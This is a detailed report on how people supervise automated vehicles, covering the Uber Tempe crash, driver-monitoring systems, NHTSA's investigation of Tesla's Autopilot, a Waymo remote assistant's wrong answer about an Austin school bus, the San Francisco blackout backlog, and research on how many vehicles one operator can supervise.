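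The case for holding Vasquez responsible is that her control was not very limited. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misleading instruments, she had a clear view of the road and working brakes. She had completed three weeks of training and knew that Uber banned phone use. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, impairment and lack of knowledge of the system as factors. The television show had started before the car reached a public road, so she had not simply become distracted after a long, dull watch. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet, but the phone and tablet records contradicted her.

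The NTSB, however, called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If so, Uber should have expected it from some of its operators, and the 18 it had already caught were a warning. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was predictable and avoidable. It was still unreasonable to watch television while supervising a two-tonne vehicle, and Vasquez deserved some of the blame. But Uber had made the decisions that left so little to protect Herzberg if its operator looked away, and it faced no charges. Punishing the operator also does little to protect other pedestrians if the company gives the same job to someone else.

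### How a car checks its driver

A person who buys a car with Level 2 assistance has the same duty to watch as Vasquez. The buyer usually has no special training and no supervisor who could review a video, so the car has to check whether the driver is paying attention.

The older method is **steering-wheel torque sensing**. A sensor in the steering column measures the twisting force on the wheel, and a slight pull or resistance counts as a sign that the driver is holding it. If the force stays too low for a set time, the car shows a reminder, then sounds an alarm and may eventually switch the assistance off. The measurement gives almost no information about where the driver is looking. A driver can read a phone with one hand on the wheel, and some drivers have hung weights on the wheel to silence the reminders. The sensor also causes false alarms, because a driver who is watching the road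 may hold the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect.

**Camera-based monitoring** comes closer to measuring attention. A camera films the driver's face, usually under infrared light so it works in the dark, and software estimates where the head or eyes are pointing. The car warns the driver when they have looked away for too long. A system that tracks only the head can miss a driver who lowers their eyes to a phone, and sunglasses or a covered lens can defeat eye tracking. Even a perfect camera would miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. It would also miss automation bias, since a driver who defers to the car can look attentive.

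The length of glance that triggers a warning also matters. In the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, Vasquez looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. A system that warned after three seconds would have been triggered by those seven glances but not the other 16, even though a car at 44 mph travels about 59 metres in three seconds. Adding up shorter glances would catch this pattern, but it would also produce more warnings for drivers who often check their mirrors and instruments.

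Drivers also adapt to the checks. In a study published in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. Ten drove a Volvo that helped with both steering and speed, and ten drove a Range Rover that automated only speed. By the end of the month, drivers using the Volvo's combined assistance were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start.

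In 2024, the IIHS published a study of attention reminders in which 14 people each drove a Tesla for about a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and triggered 3,858 reminders, roughly one every three miles. As they gained experience, they spent more of the time around each reminder looking away from the road or with both hands off the wheel. They also went back to other activities sooner after a reminder ended. These drivers seem to have learned from the reminders when to touch the wheel, which is all a torque sensor can check. Both studies were small, and the Tesla study used a 2020 version of Autopilot, so the exact figures may not apply to newer cars with camera monitoring.

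### The Autopilot investigation and recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot on 13 August 2021 after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles and other hazards at emergency scenes. It expanded the inquiry in 2022 to look more closely at how the system kept drivers engaged, according to its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*.

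Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). They set aside 377 of these because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these collisions killed 14 people.

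Investigators had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked only in the last second. In July 2023, for example, a Tesla in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across the road, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it.

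NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for engagement, even though they were not watching the road well enough to avoid a visible hazard. Compared with other makers' Level 2 systems, Autopilot combined weak checks on drivers with few limits on where they could use it. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it could lead people to trust the system too much.

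When a driver turned the wheel with enough force, Autopilot stopped steering but continued to control the car's speed. In the other systems that NHTSA tested, steering assistance paused and then resumed by itself. Investigators examined 55 crashes in which drivers seemed to have switched off Autopilot's steering without realising it, and 43 of those cars crashed within five seconds. An eye-tracking camera would not solve this problem, because the driver also has to know what the car is still controlling.

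The investigation cannot show how often attentive drivers prevented a crash, or whether Autopilot was more dangerous per mile than other systems. Tesla mostly received automatic crash data when airbags or similar devices deployed, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA therefore relied on the circumstances of individual crashes, which are enough to show that the checks failed to catch inattentive drivers, but not to estimate how many crashes better checks would prevent.

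On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, covering all its models with Autopilot. The company acknowledged that the system's controls might not be sufficient for a feature that requires constant supervision. It issued a software update that, according to Teslarati, added checks when drivers switched on the steering assistance or used it away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising it.

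NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened a recall query to assess whether the remedy worked. According to NHTSA, the query covered 2,031,220 vehicles and listed 20 crashes. Those crashes can't show whether the update reduced the risk without figures for how far the updated cars had travelled, but the agency's own tests gave it reason to doubt that it had. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that when testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

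Drivers also had to turn on part of the remedy themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that the update's stronger slowdown, meant to alert drivers when Autopilot had disengaged, was off by default, and that NHTSA had asked Tesla how many drivers had activated it. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune he doubted Tesla had done much analysis to show that the changes would improve safety. An optional safeguard is especially weak here because the drivers who most need it may be the least likely to look for it.

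Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also requires driver supervision on the cars Tesla sells to the public. In October 2024, NHTSA began evaluating whether FSD failed to detect that poor visibility had degraded its performance, and so failed to warn the driver properly. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million vehicles and lists nine crashes. The agency closed this preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, but that does not necessarily clear FSD, since NHTSA also closes a preliminary evaluation when it moves to a fuller investigation, as it did with Autopilot in 2022.

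## Waymo's remote assistants and the Austin school bus

Unlike Rafaela Vasquez, a Waymo remote assistant only has to answer the car's questions. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an assistant answered one incorrectly, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

### From request to answer

In its letter to Senator Markey of 17 February 2026, Waymo described how its cars get help.

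1. The driving system meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might be useful. It may send a request even if it could confidently proceed without an answer.
2. Waymo matches the request with a free agent from a shared pool. The agent must hold a certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at what the car transmits and enters a reply, which may be a fact or a suggested path.
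4. Meanwhile, the system keeps control of the car and usually resolves the question itself.
5. If the agent's reply is still needed, the system accepts or rejects it.
6. The agent goes back to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

Waymo illustrates the fifth step with a car that received a suggested path just as a cyclist was about to enter that path. The car waited for the cyclist to pass before moving.

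Steps 2 to 5 take seconds on average, and very little of that is transmission time. The median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A message and its reply therefore take roughly 0.3 or 0.5 seconds in transit, and the agent's reading and thinking probably account for most of the rest.

A response that takes a few seconds is too slow for an emergency, and Waymo does not use requests for remote assistance to avoid collisions. Eleven days after the Austin error, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road between stopped vehicles. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an agent called 911 after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb. The girl reported minor injuries.

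Agents must pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain before returning to live work. Supervisors review a sample of replies, and Waymo measures correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time gives agents a reason to answer quickly, which could discourage them from looking twice. Waymo does not explain how it weighs speed against correctness.

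### What 43 cars per agent means

Waymo's 70 or so agents and 3,000 cars amount to roughly 43 cars per agent. This staffing ratio is a poor measure of workload, because no agent has 43 cars on a screen and some of the fleet will be parked or charging at any given time. An agent's workload depends on how often requests arrive, how long each one takes and how many colleagues hold the right certificate.

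Waymo's mileage is a better starting point for estimating agents' workload. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, which averages about 24,000 miles an hour, or 340 for each agent on duty. Each agent would receive about 68 requests an hour if the cars sent one every five miles, but only three or four if they sent one every 100 miles. Both rates are compatible with 43 cars per agent, and Waymo has not disclosed the actual rate. An hourly average also doesn't show surges like the one during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

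One request every five miles is a plausible rate. In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the company's cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas, Gizmodo reported. A company spokesperson said a session began every four to five miles. According to Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), Vogt said that the cars often requested help before they were certain to need it, and that many sessions resolved themselves before a person looked.

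Cruise had roughly one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and agents answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, according to its spokesperson, quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. At 2% to 4% of driving time, 15 to 20 cars would keep an agent busy for 30% to 80% of a shift, or less if the cars resolved many requests themselves.

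At the same percentages, 43 cars would produce between 0.9 and 1.7 simultaneous sessions per agent. Waymo could not answer promptly at that level, so either its cars need less help than Cruise's did or a large part of the fleet is off the road at any time, and probably both are true. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile, but it gave no figures.

### The morning of 12 January

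At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and the two stop arms on the driver's side were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus displaying these signals. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

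The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

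The driving system flagged its uncertainty instead of failing silently. It stopped in the right place and sent the remote agent a sensible question, but the agent's reply turned a lawful stop into a violation. If nobody had answered and the car had stayed where it was, the only result would have been a short wait.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent said no or described what was on the agent's screen. If the picture was too poor to show the signals, the agent could not have verified whether they were on. Flashing lights can look dark in an image captured between flashes, although an extended stop arm stays out. If the picture was clear, the agent may have misread it or the question. The vehicles driving past could also have suggested that the signals were off. Waymo would need better images to solve the first problem, but they might not help an agent who took a cue from the traffic.

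The passing vehicles may also have influenced the car. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that they prompted it to ask for help. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say that the passing vehicles caused the request.

### Why the car accepted a false answer

Waymo's system can refuse an unsafe path because it can compare the suggested route with the position and movement of everything its sensors detect. It had much less evidence for checking the answer about the bus, because the car sent the question when its own evidence was inconclusive. Once the system accepted "No", it treated the bus as an ordinary stationary vehicle with a clear lane beside it, and a collision check would not detect a problem with driving on. But drivers have to stop for a school bus even when the lane is clear, because a child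 may be about to step into it.

The system could still have given its own evidence some weight. Suppose it estimated from its sensors an 80% probability that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time (both numbers are invented). Before the reply, the odds are 4 to 1 that the signals are on. A "No" is 99 times as likely if they are off as if they are on, so the odds after a "No" are 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. Software that acted on the more likely alternative would drive on, while software that required the risk to be below 1% would stay stopped.

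The calculation also shows that accurate agents can make a car more vulnerable to their rare mistakes. If agents were right only 90% of the time, the same "No" would leave a 31% chance that the signals were on, and the car would have a much stronger reason to wait.

A car that overrules its agents too easily might wait indefinitely behind a broken-down bus with a jammed stop arm, which is the sort of case that remote assistance exists to resolve. But in Austin, a wrong "No" could have led the car to hit a child, while a wrong "Yes" would only have delayed an empty car. It would therefore be reasonable for the software to require more evidence for "No", such as a second agent's agreement or a view of the stop arms folding back.

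The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites this incident against the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The incident refutes the assurance as broadly stated, but it does not show that a Waymo car would follow a suggested path into a person, because the lane the car used was empty.

### Recalls before and after the error

Waymo had already recalled its software because of how its cars behaved around school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software could wrongly determine that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with this behaviour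 and no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

That defect differs from the 12 January incident, in which the car stayed still until an agent gave it a wrong answer. A software fix that stops a car from moving off too soon would not correct the agent's answer. In December, Waymo met the Austin school district to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). This suggests that the signals themselves were also hard for the system to read.

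The district had asked Waymo in November to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, and the violations continued after the update. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January, Austin had recorded 23 violations since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

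In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents that concerned the agency happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA also plans to find out what caused these later incidents, which could show whether other agents gave wrong answers or whether the car usually made the mistake by itself.

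Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. A city without them could have the same problem and far fewer citations.

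Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions, but the officer was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo presented both recalls as improvements to its driving system.

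The NTSB has only preliminary findings on the Austin bus and has not determined a probable cause. When it opened the investigation in January 2026, it expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. His office asked for the rate of requests, which none of the companies disclosed, and asked how often a person's input changed the vehicle's plan.

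Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding its system's performance, since the car resolves most of them without help. Waymo has a point, because a car that requests confirmation at every set of roadworks may be safer than one that more often proceeds when uncertain. May Mobility also warned that the companies' figures were not comparable and could mislead.

But Markey's question about changed plans largely avoids this objection, because it leaves out requests that made no difference. Waymo withheld that figure too, as a trade secret, although it wrote that it keeps detailed records of requests by city and time of day. The number of replies also matters for judging the agents. To use invented numbers again, if agents were wrong once in 1,000 replies, they would make one error every two days at 500 replies a day and 50 errors a day at 50,000. Neither the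 error rate nor the number of replies is public.

Waymo also treated logs of individual incidents as confidential, so outsiders depend on audits or on evidence from other people's cameras. In 2025, TÜV SÜD, a certification company, spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance sites and confirmed that its policies and practices followed the industry's guidance. Such an audit can establish that agents receive proper training, but it is weaker evidence that their answers are right.

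Markey's office objected to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote assistants and need a local driving licence but not an American one. No other company in the inquiry used assistants overseas. The office asked whether the agent in the Austin case held a US licence, and whether a slow connection had left the agent with outdated information.

The NTSB's account makes both explanations unlikely. The agent was in Michigan, and although the NTSB does not mention a licence, Waymo's policy of accepting Philippine licences applies to its agents in the Philippines. The agent also had to report whether a bus's signals were on, which requires good eyesight and a clear picture more than knowledge of Texas traffic law. The car and the bus were both stationary, so despite the latency, a picture 150 milliseconds old would have looked the same as a live one. A frozen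 video feed could have caused the error, but that can happen to an agent in any country.

The concerns could still apply in other cases. An agent who has never driven in the United States might misjudge who has the right of way at an unusual junction. Delay matters more in moving traffic, and the companies' typical one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Markey's office cites 300 milliseconds as a dangerous level, but that figure comes from research on remote driving. The office acknowledges that neither research nor federal rules have established a dangerous level for remote assistance.

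The danger level is more relevant to Tesla, whose operators can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator may take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the driving system grants access. Tesla also requires a check of the connection first. Remote driving is meant to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a roadside team.

At 10 mph a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. If video reached a remote operator with that delay, the car would travel that far before the operator saw a pedestrian step out. The operator's reaction time and the return signal would add to the distance. Tesla did not give Markey its average or worst-case latency.

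## The San Francisco blackout and the limits of a shared operator pool

On Saturday 20 December 2025, three weeks before an agent gave a car in Austin a wrong answer, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo cars that stopped at dark traffic lights to request help stayed there until an agent replied, and the agents could not reply fast enough.

### How the backlog built up

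Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. If a car's software is not confident that the car should go, it may request confirmation from a remote assistant. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that the car then waits for the assistant's reply, which it does not do for many other requests.

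The timings below come from Waymo's filing, the city's filing (SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026), and figures from the power company, PG&E, in Smart Cities Dive (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins; it peaks two hours later at about 130,000 customers |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
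| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car in the way of a fire crew |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall of its cars |
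| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The cars coped for the first few hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that problems arose as the outage continued into the evening. According to The Voice of San Francisco, he explained that the cars met more dark intersections and sent more requests, which increasingly overloaded the system.

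Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both described these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure is the number of stops, an average of about two per car.

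Waymo says the total number of long stops includes some caused by ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have crossed more than four signals for each long stop. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff, tow trucks or first responders retrieved the remaining cars, just over 60. These figures don't show how long the cars stood still, because a two-minute stop counts the same as a 40-minute one. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

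Waymo suspended its service nearly five hours after the outage began. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said the company had wanted riders to reach their destinations. Waymo also told the hearing that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. The suspension did not clear the streets straight away. Cars heading to depots still had to cross dark intersections, which may be one reason most complaints came after 5:55 p.m.

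Before Waymo published its account, other explanations were plausible. The outage had also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the cars might have lost contact with their agents. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that the cars might have been rejecting the agents' advice, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's figures point to overload as the main cause, but they do not rule out a poor assignment system, since a badly managed queue would have made the overload worse.

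### Blocked ambulances and a busy hotline

San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo blocked a city bus or tram, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city's transport agency warned that its records undercount the incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. It also warned that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

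The ambulance is the clearest case of harm to an emergency response. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 p.m. to ask the company to move the car, and again at 5:55 p.m. to ask when its field team would arrive. Meanwhile, a fire engine on its way to a burning building found a Waymo car across Grant Avenue. At 5:32 p.m., the city had told robotaxi companies to avoid the area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold.

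Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was meant to be the fallback when a car could not get help, but the blackout overloaded both channels. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly. Waymo had already had a warning during an emergency in June 2025, when five calls to the hotline produced no effective response and the mayor stepped in in a similar way.

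Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had to move themselves, while the city documented at least four. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, said her colleagues had become "default roadside assistance" for the company.

The stops also raise a question about Waymo's classification as a Level 4 system. Smith says Level 3 is arguably the better label if a car waiting for assistance pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not. He has spent years trying to add a minimum requirement to SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition.

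### Why a shared pool works until it doesn't

Sharing agents saves labour as long as cars need help at different times. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 25 agents, each answer takes 30 seconds, and each car waits until an agent answers. If each car sends one request every 30 minutes of driving, the fleet sends about 33 a minute and keeps about 17 agents busy.

The cars need help independently of one another, so the number of agents needed at any moment stays close to 16, with a standard deviation of about 4, and an agent is almost always free. If the company instead gave each agent a fixed group of 40 cars, the workload would be the same, but two cars in a group would often need their agent at the same time. On the usual assumption that answer times vary randomly around their average, a car would wait about 45 seconds on average, compared with a fraction of a second in the shared pool.

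A blackout makes the requests **correlated**, meaning one event triggers many at once. Every car in the area encounters dark traffic signals, then more a few blocks later. Suppose each car now sends a request every 3 minutes of driving.

1. If nobody had to wait, the fleet would send about 286 requests a minute.
2. Each agent can give two answers a minute, so the pool cannot give more than 50.
3. At 50 answers a minute, the agents need 1,000/50 = 20 minutes to answer every car once.
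4. A car spends 3 of those 20 minutes driving. The response time is therefore 1,000/50 − 3 = 17 minutes.
5. At any moment, 17/20 of the fleet, or about 850 cars, is stopped.

The pool saturates once cars request help more often than every 19.5 minutes, because 19.5 minutes of driving and half a minute with an agent make up the same 20-minute cycle. Requests only have to become about one and a half times as frequent as on a normal day to create a queue that the agents cannot clear. If the time between requests suddenly fell from 30 minutes to 3, more than half of the fleet would be stopped within about three minutes, leaving a manager very little time to notice and call in more staff.

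Even with ten more agents, the response time would be about 11 minutes and about 790 cars would be stopped. The company would need about 143 agents, nearly six times its normal number, to answer every request promptly.

Waymo's pool was larger relative to the affected fleet. If its usual 70 or so agents were on duty on 20 December, there was one for every 12 cars that entered the blackout area. At 30 seconds per answer, they could have answered one request from each car about every six minutes, as long as no car in another city needed help. A backlog still formed, so requests must have been more frequent, answers must have taken longer, or Waymo must have had fewer agents available for San Francisco.

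The example leaves out that a stopped robotaxi can block the one behind it, which then cannot move even after an agent has answered its request. Smith noticed this in pictures of the blackout and pointed out that agents may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, describes six Waymo cars blocking an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more closing a road at Alamo Square. An agent who sees one car's cameras and takes requests in the order they arrive may not know which car is at the front.

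### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond earlier. In the illustrative fleet, the queue would end without any new agents if each car sent a request every 20 minutes instead of every 3, so reducing requests is probably better than hiring enough agents for the worst day.

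However, a car that asks for confirmation less often relies more on its own reading of the intersection, and Waymo introduced the check out of caution during its early deployment. If the car's reading is wrong, the result is a silent failure instead of a delay. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but neither Waymo's blog post nor its filing states how many had an agent's confirmation.

Waymo told the hearing that it had introduced a form of triage for the remaining requests, given its hotline staff more training and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents. Cooper could not say how many people it had added. He also would not commit to the proposal to feed the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into Waymo's software. Such a feed would have kept cars away from the fire on Grant Avenue without a phone call.

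These changes were harder to judge because Waymo withheld information about the stopped cars. In January, a Waymo representative refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stopped, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later but kept their locations and durations confidential. The city wants those details to find out, for example, whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations.

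### Later stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan

Waymo's cars jammed again on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks show over the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens were stranded in traffic around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). At one corner, a disabled Waymo car blocked a line of others. In SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), a resident said the human drivers at the back took a while to realise that the robotaxis weren't moving and that they had to overtake them one by one.

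Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and did not mention a backlog of requests. A blackout alert would not have helped here, because the signals were working. The two events still share a weakness, because a crowd, like a power cut, affects many cars in one place at once. When the first robotaxi in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights", Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED (*San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026).

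State regulators had asked Waymo in May for its procedures during major disruptions. They approved its expansion to more of California on 14 August, six weeks after the fireworks. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the California Public Utilities Commission ruled in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that such concerns were outside the scope of the approval and that safe driving on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles.

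Waymo acted earlier when heavy rain flooded San Francisco on 18 November 2026. It reduced its fleet in advance because of the forecast, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). At least two cars still got stuck. Taking cars off the road beforehand reliably protects the operator pool, but it only works for predictable events, and it removes the service when people may need a ride most.

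In Wuhan, China, the cause lay in the robotaxi service itself. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars froze at the same time, and some trapped their passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The stopped cars made up roughly a tenth of the local fleet. Police suspected a system failure (Caixin Global, 2026). Nobody was hurt, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars (Wang, 2026).

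Remote agents may be unable to do much about a failure of this kind, however many are on duty. But the passengers all needed help at once. One passenger called customer service more than a dozen times over 30 minutes before he got through, and staff then told him to stay in the car, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). After an hour surrounded by traffic, he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to safety. A driver can move only one car at a time, so a company that uses drivers as a backup during a fleet-wide failure needs many more drivers than it has remote agents. China suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles in response, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

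### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Robotics researchers had been working on the ratio of machines to people long before robotaxis carried passengers. They call the number of machines that one person can supervise, before some have to wait or go unattended, the **fan-out**. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimated it from two quantities:

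fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. While one machine runs by itself, the person can attend to others. The formula adds one to count the machine the person started with.

With 30 minutes of neglect time and 30 seconds of interaction time, the fan-out is 61, well above the illustrative fleet's 40 cars per agent. If neglect time falls to 19.5 minutes, the fan-out is exactly 40 and the pool saturates. At 3 minutes, the fan-out is 7. Neglect time on an ordinary day is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a company needs in a blackout.

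Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, and Paul Mitchell argued that the formula is too optimistic even on an ordinary day, because it ignores the time that machines spend waiting. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), they added waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs a moment to get oriented, or has not noticed that the drone needs attention. In the simulation, including these delays cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, and the failure to notice accounted for most of the loss. The cut was still 36% in a highly automated version in which the operator dealt only with exceptions. A 36% cut would reduce the fan-out of 61 to 39, just below the 40 cars assigned to each agent in the example. The real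 loss for robotaxis may be smaller, because a car that sends a request is harder to overlook than a drone that sends no signal.

Experiments differ widely on how many vehicles one operator can handle, depending on how much each vehicle can do by itself. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005), in *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones while searching for targets and monitoring the drones' systems. The tasks interfered with each other, and the pilots did better when they had an autopilot or automatic alerts. At this level of automation, even a second vehicle adds substantially to the operator's workload.

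Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested far more autonomous vehicles in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse. The researchers also suggested that, more generally, performance declines markedly once operators are busy more than 70% of the time.

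If that 70% limit applies to remote assistance, agents in the illustrative pool might start giving worse answers well before the pool saturates, when no queue is visible. They are busy about 66% of the time when each car asks for help every 30 minutes, and would pass 70% at one request every 28 minutes. The threshold for robotaxis could be higher or lower, however, because a missile operator follows the same vehicles throughout a mission, while a Waymo agent answers one question and moves on.

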